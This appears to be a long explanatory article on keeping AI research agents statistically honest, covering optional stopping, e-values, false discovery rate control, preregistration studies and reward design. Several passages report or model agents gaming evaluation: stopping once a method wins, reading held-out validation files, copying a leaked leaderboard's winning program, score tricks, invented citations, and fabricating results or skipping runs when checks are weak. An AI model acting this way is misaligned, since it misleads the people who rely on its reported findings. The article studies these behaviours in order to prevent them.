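Suppose an agent compares a new training method with an old one that is equally good. For each random seed, it trains a model with each method and records the difference in accuracy, which has a standard deviation of one percentage point. After ten seeds, the new method leads by 0.30 points on average. The agent divides this lead by its standard error, 1/√10 ≈ 0.32 points, to get a z-score of 0.95. Significance at the 5% level requires 1.96, so the agent adds ten more seeds. The lead is now 0.25 points and z is 1.12. After 30 seeds, the lead is 0.37 points and z is 2.03, so the agent stops and reports a significant improvement. If it had continued to 50 seeds, the lead would have shrunk to 0.10 points and z to 0.71.

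An agent that tests at the 5% level after each of five equally spaced batches will find a significant difference 14% of the time when none exists, according to figures from 1969 that Daniël Lakens cites in *Sequential Analysis*. About half of these false positives favour the new method, so an agent that stops only when its own method wins reports a false improvement about 7% of the time, instead of 2.5% with a single test. Counting false positives in both directions, the rate is 19% after ten tests, according to lecture slides by Zhang, and Lakens gives 37% after 100 and 53% after 1,000. With no limit on the number of tests, the agent will eventually find a significant result.

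Five independent tests would give a higher rate, 23%. Repeated looks raise the rate less because each test reuses the data from the one before. But optional stopping is harder to detect than hidden tests. The agent's log contains 30 completed seeds and its paper reports all 30, so the paper omits no runs. A reader could tell that the agent should have continued to 50 only from a stopping rule dated before the first run.

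### Fixed samples and planned looks

The simplest rule is to fix the number of seeds in advance. For a test at the 5% level with 80% power, the number needed is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the differences and δ is the smallest average difference worth detecting. With σ = 1 and δ = 0.4 percentage points, n is 49. The agent can watch the results arrive as long as it cannot act on them. The drawback is that it must finish all 49 seeds even if one method is obviously better after ten.

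A group-sequential test allows a planned number of early looks but requires a stricter threshold. Pocock's version uses the same threshold at every look (2.41 for five looks). O'Brien and Fleming's version is very strict at first and relaxes later, with a threshold of 2.04 × √(5/k) at look k of five.

| Seeds so far | Average lead (points) | z | Pocock threshold | O'Brien–Fleming threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
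| 10 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 2.41 | 4.56 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 1.12 | 2.41 | 3.23 |
| 30 | 0.37 | 2.03 | 2.41 | 2.63 |
| 40 | 0.22 | 1.39 | 2.41 | 2.28 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 2.41 | 2.04 |

Neither version lets the agent claim success at 30 seeds. Pocock's version makes it easier to stop early, but to keep 80% power the agent must plan for about 23% more seeds than a fixed test needs. The O'Brien-Fleming version needs only about 3% more, so it is the better choice when an agent would stop early only for a large effect.

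Both versions depend on keeping to the schedule. James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* describes how McPherson calculated that a significance threshold of 1.07% at each of ten looks at the data keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%. He also insisted that researchers write the number and timing of the looks into the protocol. An agent that finds no significant result at any of its planned looks and then adds another raises its false-positive rate above 5%.

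### Evidence that an agent can check at any time

E-values remove the need for a schedule. An e-value measures the evidence against the null hypothesis, the claim that there is no effect. It is never negative, and its average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) compares it to the winnings of someone who bets against the null hypothesis in a game that is fair if that hypothesis is true, so large winnings suggest that the hypothesis is false.

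Brannath and Fischer (2026), in *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs*, explain how to combine e-values as data arrive. The agent calculates an e-value for each new batch and multiplies them all together:

M_t = E_1 × E_2 × … × E_t.

It can reject the null hypothesis as soon as this running product reaches 1/α, where α is the significance level. For α = 5%, the threshold is 20. Ville's inequality guarantees that if the null hypothesis is true,

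P(M_t ≥ 1/α at any time t) ≤ α.

This works because no stopping strategy can make a fair game profitable on average. Suppose a gambler starts with $1 and stops on reaching $20. If the gambler reached $20 more than 5% of the time, they would finish with more than 0.05 × $20 = $1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game.

Suppose an agent records only which method wins on each seed. Under the null hypothesis, the new method wins half the time. The agent bets that the new method wins 75% of the time. Each e-value is the probability of the outcome under the agent's bet divided by its probability under the null hypothesis, so a win gives 0.75/0.50 = 1.5 and a loss gives 0.25/0.50 = 0.5. If the null hypothesis is true, the expected e-value is 1.

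If the new method loses on the third and seventh seeds and wins on the rest, the running product after each seed is 1.5, 2.25, 1.13, 1.69, 2.53, 3.80, 1.90, 2.85, 4.27, 6.41, 9.61, 14.4 and 21.6. The agent can stop after the 13th seed and reject the null hypothesis. If it had run out of computing time after the 12th, it could have reported 14.4, and another agent could have continued from that value with new seeds. An agent can also change its bet between seeds, as long as it fixes each bet before seeing that seed's result.

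The drawback is lower power when the budget is limited. If the new method really wins on 75% of seeds, a one-sided test on a fixed 23 seeds detects this 80% of the time, while the running product reaches 20 within 23 seeds only 61% of the time. Without a limit, the product is certain to reach 20 eventually. It takes about 25 seeds on average, but 13 or fewer in 35% of cases.

*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* cites work showing that Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data, are immune to optional stopping only under specific conditions on the hypotheses and the prior. Researchers sometimes assume that this immunity holds in general.

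### POPPER

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, built an early agent system on this guarantee. They named it POPPER, after the philosopher Karl Popper. It takes a broad claim, such as "gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2", a protein used in immune signalling. One agent proposes a measurable consequence to test. It sees the names and descriptions of the available data but not the data themselves, so it cannot choose a test by its result. A language model checks that the test is relevant, and a second agent runs the analysis and returns a p-value, p. The system converts this to an e-value,

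e = κ × p^(κ−1), with κ fixed in advance between 0 and 1,

and multiplies it into the running product. It stops when the product reaches 1/α or it has used up its allowance of tests.

For ZAP70, the first test gave no evidence (p = 1), which lowered the product from 1 to 0.5. The second (p = 0.0088) raised it to 2.67. The third produced no p-value, and the fourth (p = 0.00047) raised the product to 30.78, well above the threshold of 10 for a 10% significance level. These totals imply that κ was 0.5 and that the failed third test counted as a p-value of 1, halving the product. This rule is sensible for agents because they gain nothing by letting an unpromising test crash.

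The conversion discards a lot of evidence. With κ = 0.5, a p-value of 0.05 becomes an e-value of only 2.2, and a single test would need a p-value of about 0.0006 to reach an e-value of 20.

Huang and colleagues measured false positives on data they had shuffled so that the hypotheses were false. At the 10% level, POPPER wrongly accepted 8–10% of these hypotheses across three benchmarks and detected 58–64% of the real effects. Without the relevance check, the false positive rate rose to 13–34%. With a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, it reached 23% on one benchmark and 78% on another. Ville's inequality does not limit false positives when the agents calculate p-values incorrectly or test something irrelevant to the hypothesis.

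The second ZAP70 test shows how hard relevance is to judge. It checked whether the gene's activity correlates with that of interleukin-2 genes across tissues. Genes used by immune cells tend to correlate because some tissues contain more of those cells, even if neither gene regulates the other. Shuffling the data should remove this correlation too, so the measured error rates probably do not include cases where it is mistaken for evidence of regulation.

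Nine computational biologists who tried one of the benchmarks had error rates and power similar to POPPER's, although the comparison was too small to detect modest differences. POPPER was 9.7 times faster, but it worked only with existing databases. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* argues that agents should also design new experiments that could prove a claim wrong.

Later work has applied the same mathematics to other problems. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) considers how one party can test another's claims when the other party chooses its experiments as it goes. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) uses the same mathematics to choose a trained model's settings.

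### Many hypotheses and many agents

E-values protect against extra false positives when an agent tests one hypothesis repeatedly. They do not by themselves correct for testing many hypotheses, as *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) points out. An agent that tests 2,000 hypotheses can divide the significance level by 2,000, but it will then miss most real effects. A common alternative is to control the false discovery rate, the average proportion of reported discoveries that are false.

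Standard methods for this need all the p-values at once, whereas an agent usually gets results one at a time and uses each to choose its next hypothesis. Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, built a system for agents around LORD, a method that decides on each hypothesis as it arrives. LORD treats the permitted error as a budget. Each test spends some of it, and each discovery earns some back. The threshold for test t is

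α_t = γ_t × W₀ + (α − W₀) × Σ γ_(t−τ),

where α is the target false discovery rate, W₀ is the starting budget, and the sum runs over the positions τ of earlier discoveries. The weights γ add up to 1 and shrink over time, so recent discoveries count most.

In Sargsyan's example, the target is 5% and the starting budget is 0.005, which makes the first threshold 0.00027. The first hypothesis passes with a p-value of 0.00009, and the threshold rises to 0.00247. The second has a p-value of 0.048, which would pass an ordinary 5% test but fails here. The threshold then drops to 0.00057.

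Sargsyan also simulated 2,000 hypotheses, of which 200 were true. Ordinary tests at the 5% level found about 128 of the true hypotheses but produced about 90 false positives, a false discovery rate of 41%. LORD cut the rate to 1.1%, far below the 5% target, but found only about 58 of the true hypotheses.

If the agent can wait until the end to decide what to report, it can use a method called e-BH. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, tested it on agents that look for patterns in the behaviour of other AI models, such as writing longer recipes in French than in English. Without statistical control, 40% to nearly all of the patterns the agents reported were false, depending on the search method.

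E-BH ranks K hypotheses by their e-values and accepts the top k, where k is the largest number for which k times the k-th highest e-value is at least K/α, and α is the target false discovery rate. With 20 hypotheses and a 10% target, K/α is 200. A single hypothesis would need an e-value of 200 to pass on its own, but five could pass together with e-values of 40 each. The guarantee on the false discovery rate holds even if the hypotheses overlap, as an agent's ideas often do. In the experiments, e-BH brought the false discovery rate down to around the target but lost 36% of the true discoveries on average.

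E-BH also requires the agent to set a maximum number of hypotheses in advance. Madras and colleagues' method, DISCO, adjusts to the number the agent actually tests, but its basic version shows the agent only a coarse category for the strength of evidence so far when it chooses the next hypothesis. DISCO made more true discoveries than the other methods with the same 10% target. Since nobody has a complete list of a model's behaviours, a discovery counted as true if it held up in 100 new queries.

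Agents that work on the same problem need to share one budget. In the earlier example, where agents at 20 laboratories each test the same false hypothesis once, the false discovery rate is 5% for each agent but 64% for the group. With a shared LORD budget, however, an agent that tests many bad ideas lowers the thresholds for all the others.

An agent can also exploit a limit on the false discovery rate by testing hypotheses that are obviously true. Nineteen trivial discoveries and one false one give a rate of 5%, although the only surprising claim is wrong. With LORD, the trivial discoveries also add to the error budget for later tests, which makes the false claim easier to accept. Whoever approves the hypotheses has to keep trivial ones out.

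### Fixing the rule for changing course

A plan can let an agent change course if it fixes the rules for doing so. In Waks and Glocker's study contracts, the adaptation policy sets these rules. It states which decisions may depend on results, which options the agent may search, when the agent must stop, how the number of runs can grow or shrink, and which changes need new approval. An agent that departs from the policy must either file an explicit amendment or continue in a separate exploratory branch, where its results support only weaker claims.

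Clinical trials have worked this way for more than 30 years. In what Brannath and Fischer call an adaptive design, researchers can look at the first stage of a trial and then redesign the second, without having written down beforehand how they would respond. One way to do this is Fisher's product test, in which researchers calculate a separate p-value from each stage's data and reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level if the product of the two is at most 0.0087.

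Suppose an agent runs 20 seeds and gets a p-value of 0.10. It suspects that the effect is real but small, so it plans 80 more seeds. The p-value from those 80 alone must be at most 0.0087/0.10 = 0.087. If the first p-value had been 0.50, the limit would be 0.017. The limit does not depend on the size of the second stage, so the agent can choose that size after seeing the first result. But it must choose before the new data arrive, so every amendment needs a trustworthy date.

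Brannath and Fischer prove that adaptive designs and e-value tests are formally equivalent, although people use them differently. An adaptive design usually uses its whole 5% false-positive allowance and ends in a yes or a no. An e-value test usually leaves part of the allowance unused, so the agent can continue later, but the test has less power. In the example with 23 seeds, the running product gives a false positive only 2.5% of the time.

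For an agent comparing two training methods, an adaptation policy could look like this:

| Change | Treatment | Status of the result |
|---|---|---|
| A power cut stops a run | Repeat with the same seed, as the policy allows | Confirmatory |
| The e-value is still below 20 | Add seeds, up to the registered maximum | Confirmatory |
| Made-up answers expose a fault in the marking script before any results are visible | Dated amendment; rescore every answer | Confirmatory |
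| The agent finds the same fault because its method is losing | Dated amendment; report scores before and after the repair | Exploratory until new data confirm it |
| The agent replaces accuracy with speed after seeing the results | Separate branch | Exploratory |

Each amendment should record the time, the reason, the runs it affects and the results the agent had already seen. An agent can write this in seconds, but if a person has to approve every change, an overnight experiment could stop at the first problem and wait until morning. The policy should therefore allow routine changes in advance. It must still be specific, since permission to use "any reasonable metric" would bring back the freedom the plan was meant to remove.

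There is little practical experience with such policies for agents. Waks and Glocker's software can enforce rules for admitting and retrying jobs, and they have tried this in one integration test. They have specified rules for early stopping and for switching to a revised plan but have not yet implemented them.

### When an untouched holdout set is enough

An agent does not need most of these methods if it finishes exploring, freezes its method and tests it once on data it has never used. Before the freeze, it can explore as freely as it likes, as Liu's agents did before a program tested their models on 360 unseen months. An agent that can generate new data on demand can use a fresh batch of seeds for the test. It can stop exploring whenever it wants and then run 50 new seeds once, but the log must show that it ran only one such batch.

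The agent must be unable to reach the held-out data. Sargsyan told a language model where the validation file was and instructed it to use any validation data it could find. Every working program it wrote opened the file. When the programs ran in a sandbox without the file, none could open it. Under ordinary instructions, the model never tried to open the file.

An agent that uses one result to choose its next hypothesis also needs fresh data for the next test, so Sargsyan's system gives each hypothesis its own part of the held-out data. With ten hypotheses, each test uses a tenth of that data, which makes its standard error about 3.2 times as large as it would be with all of it. On a small wine dataset, none of five proposed improvements passed, and the lowest p-value was 0.125. On a dataset of 6,000 points, with about 720 held-out examples for each hypothesis, the same procedure found all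 three real improvements and rejected both false ones. When data are too scarce to divide, the reusable holdout adds noise to the answers to the agent's queries so that the agent can query the same data repeatedly.

When each run takes ten minutes, a single test on fresh seeds is usually the best choice, because 50 seeds for each of two methods take only about 17 hours on one machine. When each run takes a day, stopping at 30 seeds per method instead of 50 saves 40 machine-days, which can justify the stricter thresholds and extra planning of a group-sequential test.

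## Tests of agents made to commit in advance

Sealed plans and stopping rules make it harder for an agent to mislead its readers, but they do not necessarily improve the research itself. In one 2026 study, agents that had to predict each result beforehand did no better than agents that did not. In a second, most p-hacked analyses failed when researchers repeated them on a language model released later. In a third, agents under enforced checks verified their work more often, but nearly all reached the same wrong conclusion as agents without the checks.

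### Taking the scientific method apart

In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) had an agent write programs to find DNA motifs, the short patterns where particular proteins attach to DNA. The agent followed a routine modelled on the scientific method. In each round, it had to write a hypothesis, predict a range for its next score, write and test a program, and explain any difference between the prediction and the result. Its best program outscored a standard tool on 132 datasets (0.842 against 0.803, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) and ran 11 times faster, which seemed to show that the routine worked.

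Smith then tested which parts of the routine had contributed. Ten versions of the agent each did ten runs of 15 scored attempts, all with GLM-4.7. Several versions each left out one part of the routine. The simplest version gave the agent only the problem, the scoring interface, a baseline program and its own last attempt. For comparison, Smith collected 202 single draws, in each of which a fresh agent wrote only one program, and calculated the expected best score from 15 draws. The comparison is fair because 15 draws need as many evaluations as one run.

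| Version | Average score after 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Minimal prompt | 0.890 |
| Routine without explaining prediction errors | 0.854 |
| Routine without notes on causes | 0.849 |
| No routine | 0.846 |
| Best of 15 single draws | 0.846 |
| Routine without predictions | 0.843 |
| Full routine | 0.794 |

The full routine did worse than the single draws and used seven to eight times as many tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), largely because the agent kept rereading its own records. Only the minimal prompt clearly beat the single draws, regardless of which of two prompts produced them.

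Even that advantage disappeared on a separate benchmark of 53 datasets. The best program from the minimal prompt scored 0.874 there, the best from the full routine 0.877, and the best single draw 0.876. In one run without the routine, the score on the separate benchmark rose from 0.816 to 0.844 and then fell to 0.699, even as the score on the original test kept rising.

### Predictions that made no difference

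The agent scored 0.049 higher without predictions than with the full routine. Removing them may have helped, but ten runs per version were enough to reliably detect only differences of at least 0.063. The version without predictions also omitted a written list of obstacles, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of predicting. Still, the scores make it unlikely that predicting gave a large benefit on this task.

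The agents' predictions were also poor. In the five versions that kept the predictions, the actual score fell inside the predicted range 32% to 61% of the time, with 49% for the full routine. These percentages are hard to judge alone, because 49% would be right for a range meant to contain half the results but bad for one meant to contain 90% of them. The direction of the misses is more informative. Most fell below the range in four of the five versions, so the agents expected better programs than they wrote.

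The predictions also did not improve during a run. Coverage was lowest, at 32%, in the version where the agent did not have to explain its errors, so explaining them may have helped a little. Smith doubts that scoring agents on their predictions would help, because it would give them a second number to optimise, but none of the ten versions did this.

When Smith's prompt only told the agent to follow the scientific method, the agent wrote its hypothesis afterwards, skipped the prediction or explained away surprises, so Smith made it save a file at each step. The prompt's failure is another reason to doubt that instruction files such as K-Dense's are enough to make an agent preregister its work.

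### A plan that expected the opposite

Smith registered the experiment on 22 August 2026, before the first run. The plan fixed the main outcome, allowed early looks at the results under O'Brien–Fleming limits and capped each version at ten runs. Smith later added twelve dated amendments without editing the original text. In one lapse, a version started on 4 September although it was not in the plan, and Smith later disclosed it and labelled it exploratory. In another, Smith agreed to the last two amendments before the runs they covered, but did not ratify them in writing until three days later.

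The planned tests could detect only a fall in the score, on the assumption that removing part of the routine could not raise it. When scores rose instead, the registered tests stopped without a positive result, and Smith had to report the rise as a post hoc finding. Two-sided tests would have allowed for a rise. The plan was still useful because it shows that the routine's inventor expected it to help, which makes the negative result more credible.

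A temporary data leak let two of the single-draw agents read the study's leaderboard and submit copies of another run's winning program. Smith deleted all 36 draws from that period, and the 202 draws do not include them.

### What a better program can show about honesty

Smith concludes that agents mostly retrieve and recombine what they learned in training and do not reason their way to new knowledge. That is a large claim to base on one researcher's study of one older model and one task.

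The choice of outcome is a more serious limitation for preregistration. Smith measured whether the agent wrote a better program, and a fixed evaluator scored it, so the agent had no chance to misreport an uncertain result. A rule could make agents' reports more honest without changing that score. The routine may have affected behaviour in this way. Smith counted "return-stuffing", apparently a trick for raising the score, in 13 of 61 cases with the minimal prompt and in none of 38 with the version that kept predictions but dropped the explanations.

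A stronger model might also make better use of predictions. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that weaker models could update their beliefs and tell hypotheses apart, but struggled to turn this understanding into sharp predictions and experiments that would separate the hypotheses.

In *EvoSCM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), an agent maintained several competing causal models and recorded a prediction from each before every experiment. On a benchmark of unfamiliar physical laws, the agent's explanations scored 75% with GPT-5.5, compared with 52% for a baseline agent, and it needed about a quarter fewer experimental episodes. These comparisons test the whole system, so they do not show how much of the gain came from the predictions rather than the causal models.

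Predictions may be more useful there than in Smith's experiment because the agent's goal is to get a causal model right, and a wrong prediction helps to show which part of the model to change. Smith's agent could raise its score without understanding why a program worked.

Other systems keep similar records without testing their effect. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*, had agents study robot navigation and pair each prediction with its outcome on a card they could not alter later. In both versions of the system, roughly three-quarters of the agents' hypotheses proved false. The cards prevented the agents from rewriting a failed hypothesis, but both versions used them, so the comparison cannot show how many failures the agents would have reported without them.

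Having agents record their beliefs does not guarantee that they weigh evidence fairly either. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes a protocol in which agents state how probable they think each hypothesis is and update that figure as evidence arrives. Every hypothesis that started above 70% ended up "supported". The agents may have judged well at the start or read the evidence to suit their first guess. Finding out which would require checking their conclusions against known answers.

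### Registering for a model that does not exist yet

Withholding the data until the plan is fixed may not prevent bias when researchers use a language model to take measurements, for example to label thousands of documents. A researcher can try prompts on other documents until one gives the desired result, then register that prompt. A prompt that biases the model on those documents will probably also bias it on the withheld data.

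In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah propose withholding the LLM used in the analysis instead of the data. The researcher develops the analysis on current models, then registers the prompts, settings, statistical test and a list of eligible model families. The researcher runs the confirmatory analysis on the first eligible model released after registration. The plan must define eligibility precisely enough for an outsider to tell whether a new release qualifies, and must state what happens if that model gives too many unusable answers.

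Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two questions with known answers. In one, models had to pick out AI-written texts among 100 peer reviews from 2020, before AI writing tools were widely available, so the right answer was none. In the other, models saw 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and had to choose the day with fewer calories, which was the second day about half the time. The researchers ran 11 configurations on 20 models from four companies, varying the prompt, the randomness of the answers and the number of items per request. They counted a configuration as a successful p-hack if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or chose the second day at least 53% of the time.

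On the next model, 17 of 23 successful p-hacks (74%) failed in the review task and 32 of 44 (73%) failed in the diary task. Thomas and colleagues also preregistered a test of their own protocol in March 2026. Of the seven configurations that had produced a false effect on the last model before that date, six failed on Grok 4.20, the first eligible model released afterwards.

The diary figures are weak evidence because the 53% threshold is easy to reach by luck. A model choosing at random in each of 100 pairs would reach it 31% of the time. Across all the usable diary results, 24% reached the threshold, and a configuration that had succeeded on one model succeeded on the next 27% of the time. An earlier success therefore gave a researcher almost no advantage, but many of these "hacks" were probably small random fluctuations rather than real biases in the prompt. A one-sided test at the 5%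 level would require 59%, which only two diary results reached. In the review task, which is better evidence, 12% of all results reached the threshold, compared with 26% of those that followed a successful hack. The biases therefore sometimes carried over, but usually did not.

Waiting for a newer model without registering anything would give much less protection. Four of the six models released after the March registration had at least one configuration that produced a false effect, and a researcher free to search the configurations would have found it. The protocol could also still detect real effects. When Thomas and colleagues resampled the diary data so that one day really was lower more often, an effect found on one model reappeared on the next about as often as when they remeasured it on the same model. The median wait for a new model was about ten days.

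A researcher can still file several plans in private and report the one that succeeds, as with any form of preregistration. If each p-hack has a 73% chance of failing on the next model and the failures are independent, there is a 79% chance that at least one of five will succeed.

Thomas and colleagues recommend building the protocol into autonomous research systems but did not test it on one. They chose the 11 configurations themselves, and no agent searched for a p-hack or committed to a plan. The protocol also applies only when a language model does the measuring. An agent that compares two ways of training a neural network would have to withhold something else, such as the test data.

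### Enforced checks and a shared mistake

In *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery*, Kim (2026) ran a randomized experiment on agents that had up to a week to do open-ended research. Sixteen copies of the same agent, running on Claude Opus 5, searched a database of 12,499 metal-organic frameworks (porous crystals that can store gas) for the best material for storing methane, and each had to defend its choice. Kim gave all 16 the same scientific norms and randomly selected eight to also be subject to seven enforced checks. Among other things, the checks tested whether a structure was physically sensible, whether the agent had followed the simulation protocol, and whether it could reproduce its main result in a fresh run.

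All eight checked agents reproduced their main result before reporting it, as the checks required, compared with one of the eight unchecked agents. The checked group performed 19 acts of verification across five kinds, and the unchecked group performed nine. Excluding reproduction, the totals were 11 and eight. Only the checked agents received an appendix explaining the requirements, so the experiment does not separate the effect of enforcement from that of clearer instructions.

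The checks did not lead to better answers. Fifteen of the 16 agents, including seven of the eight checked ones, chose the same faulty database entry as the best material. The real crystal contains negatively charged ions between its layers. Whoever prepared the entry had removed them along with the solvent, leaving empty space that held extra methane in the simulation. Kim had excluded the entry in an audit before the experiment but hid this from the agents. The one agent that chose a sound material had never looked at the faulty entry.

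At least ten agents noticed warning signs, such as exposed copper atoms or very low density, but took them as reasons why the material performed so well. One checked agent correctly calculated that the structure had an unbalanced charge of +8, then balanced it with negative groups that were not in the file. Another reran its calculation with a new random seed, got almost the same number and passed every check.

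Because 15 of the 16 agents made the same mistake, the experiment had almost no chance of showing whether checks improve conclusions in general. It does show that a check can work as intended and still miss the error that matters. Preregistration has the same weakness, since a plan that named this database and simulation would have led an honest agent to the same wrong material. The agents were not careless in general. Apart from the faulty entry, they found the leading materials by very different routes, and each of the top nine in an independent calculation of 2,344 structures had been reported by at least one agent.

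The checks may also have taken time away from exploration. Unchecked agents did more exploratory work, such as modifying structures or trying to disprove their own claims (17 instances versus 10), but the difference could be due to chance. None of the checks made an agent commit to a hypothesis or an analysis in advance, so the study tests enforcement rather than preregistration.

### The missing experiment

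A direct test would give agents data with known answers, require a random half of the agents to seal an analysis plan first, and count the false claims in each group. Liu came close to this by writing a 5% rule into the prompt, but the agents could still choose how to run the test after seeing the data. About 120 datasets per group would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting a drop in false positives from 30% to 15%, and Liu already used 110 datasets with no signal. Some datasets should also contain real effects, because Liu's rule made agents miss many of them.

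Such an experiment would show how a plan affects an agent that has already been trained. No published study appears to have established whether preregistration during training produces a more honest agent. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) links the rate at which models invent citations to their stage of training, but its design cannot identify which reward caused the change. *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (2026) proposes that agents search with one measure and use a protected test to decide what counts as a discovery. It lists the effect of this approach on false discoveries as one of the comparisons that researchers still need to make.

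A developer could test whether preregistration during training has a lasting effect by training two groups of identical agents on the same research tasks with the same reward, and requiring only one group to register its plans. Both groups would then analyse new data without having to register plans. If the group that had registered plans in training made fewer false claims, the requirement would have changed how those agents work. If the groups did equally badly, any benefit of preregistration would depend on enforcing it in every study. The developer would also need to read the plans, because an agent trained this way might learn to write plans vague enough to fit any result.

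## Rewarding the design instead of the result

A result-blind reward removes an agent's motive to turn a null result into a positive one. But the agent can still gain by skipping the experiment or running it carelessly. The reward also depends on someone recognising a good plan, which AI judges currently do badly.

### What an agent gains by cheating

Suppose an agent has run an experiment and found nothing. Under a result-contingent reward, it earns B for a positive result and nothing for a null. If it invents a positive result, a check catches it with probability q, in which case it loses the bonus and pays a penalty L. Inventing the result therefore pays when

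(1 − q)B > qL.

If the bonus is B = 1, the penalty is L = 5 and the check catches a fabrication with probability q = 0.1, an agent that cheats gains 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 on average. Cheating leads to an average loss only when the check catches more than one in six fabrications.

Suppose the agent instead earns D for a good plan that it carries out and reports faithfully. It then earns D for an honest null result and at most D for an invented positive one. If the check catches the invention, the agent loses D and incurs the penalty L, so it has nothing to gain by turning a null into a positive.

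It can still gain by not running the experiment at all. A real run has some cost, s, such as computing charged to the agent's budget or the risk of a crash that leaves it with nothing to hand in. An agent that makes up plausible results, positive or null, saves s but risks losing D and paying L. Skipping the run pays when

s > q(D + L).

With D = 1, L = 5 and s = 0.2, an agent benefits from skipping a run if the check catches 2% of skipped runs, but not if it catches 10%.

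| Reward | What the agent does | Average gain at q = 2% | Average gain at q = 10% | Stops paying at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result-contingent, B = 1 | Reports a null as positive | 0.88 | 0.40 | q = 16.7% |
| Result-blind, D = 1 | Reports a null as positive | −0.12 | −0.60 | any q above 0 |
| Result-blind, D = 1 | Skips the run and invents results | 0.08 | −0.40 | q = 3.3% |

Result-blindness thus removes the motive to fake a positive result, but not the motive to fake the work itself. That is still an improvement, because a log from a separate executor can be used to check whether a job ran, but is not enough to check whether a finding is true. Skipping only part of the work is harder to deter. An agent that runs 9 of its 12 seeds and invents results for the other 3 saves less compute than one that runs none, but a spot check is also less likely to catch it.

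A developer could raise the penalty, since L is only a number subtracted from the agent's score, but false alarms limit how high it can go. Even with the logs and code, the auditing model in Luo and colleagues' experiment wrongly flagged 27% of clean projects. With D = 1 and L = 5, an honest agent facing that auditor would earn an average of 0.73 − 0.27 × 5 = −0.62 per project, so it would do better to refuse the work.

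### Acceptance and grants

A developer can copy the Registered Report by promising the reward when a reviewer approves the plan and giving it when a second check confirms that the agent carried the plan out. If the agent instead receives D on approval, it no longer risks losing D by skipping the run, so only the penalty deters it. In the example above, this raises the detection rate needed to prevent skipping from 3.3% to 4%. Without a penalty, no detection rate is high enough if the agent receives the reward on approval, but a delayed reward would still deter skipping at a detection rate above 20%.

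Funders pay before any work begins. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes Research City, a population of some ten thousand agents that share one pool of computing. A few hundred are principal investigators, which keep their identity and memory between projects and direct other agents when they win funding. A human "mayor" announces a topic and a budget, and each principal investigator in the invited labs submits either a proposal or an argument against doing the work. Three AI judges score every proposal separately, one on whether the method supports the claim, one on whether the work is worth its cost, and one on boldness. The highest-ranked proposals receive credit to buy computing.

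The judges award credit before any results exist, so a lab loses no credit if its claim fails. Some labs have reported failures. One predicted a number in its proposal and then reported that the measurement disagreed, and another found that neither of its remedies for a demographic bias worked. Unspent credit returns to the pool, so a lab cannot keep what it saves by skipping a run. In the payoff model, this brings s close to zero, at least for computing costs.

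Results can still affect funding through reputation. In Research City, reputation depends on the success of past projects, and the designer decides whether the judges can see it. If they can, and a null result does not count as a success, a lab that honestly reports null results will find its next grant harder to win, so the reward still depends on results, but with a delay. Asaria and colleagues leave open whether a well-executed negative result should count as a success. When judges see reputations, the design adds a lottery among proposals near the funding line, which limits the advantage of early winners.

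Paying for proposals also encourages agents to write more of them. One small call received almost a hundred because agents can write them with almost no effort. If the judges' scores contain random error, a lab could submit slight variations of a weak plan until one scored well, just as an agent can run 20 tests and report only the best result. The paper suggests an application fee, a limit per lab or a quick first screening, but does not test them.

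Research City has so far demonstrated the reward but not tested its effect. Asaria and colleagues have not run the same agents under a reward that depends on results, so nobody knows whether those agents would have reported fewer failures. Research City's labs have filed about 150 proposals, a few tens of which became projects. No outside reviewers have assessed the papers, and the labs disagree about the main finding, a way to train language models with about 30% less computing.

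### Training on scores for plans

In Research City, credit determines which projects go ahead. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) instead used scores for research plans to train a model. A language model read published papers and extracted from each a research goal and a rubric of ten features that a good plan should have. The model in training saw only the goal and wrote a plan. Without anyone carrying out the plan, a frozen copy of the same model graded it against the rubric and seven general guidelines, including having no overlooked flaws and being efficient in cost and effort. The reward was the share of rubric items that the plan met without breaking a guideline, minus a penalty if the plan ran over 750 words.

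Machine-learning experts compared plans from before and after the training for 100 research goals, and preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons. In nearly three-quarters, they judged it sounder and more likely to lead to good research. They found it more feasible in only 36%, because training had made the plans more complicated. The average score rose modestly, from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10.

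This reward cannot depend on the plan's results, since there are none. But the rubrics came from published papers, and for machine learning only from papers that leading conferences had accepted. Most published papers report that something worked, so a rubric may favour choices that happened to succeed over equally sensible ones that did not. A research agent also needs to learn to carry out experiments and report them honestly, and this reward gives it practice only in planning them.

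### How well AI judges recognise a sound plan

A result-blind reward is only as good as the judgement of the plan. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu et al., 2026) tested 12 language models on 1,099 research proposals, reconstructed without the results from papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference. It labelled each proposal sound or unsound based on the soundness scores the conference's reviewers had given the paper, and excluded papers with middling scores or reviewers who disagreed.

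On average, the models approved 92% of the sound proposals and 74% of the unsound ones, so they were only about 1.2 times as likely to approve a sound proposal as an unsound one. If half of an agent's proposals are unsound, 45% of the proposals that such a judge approves will be unsound.

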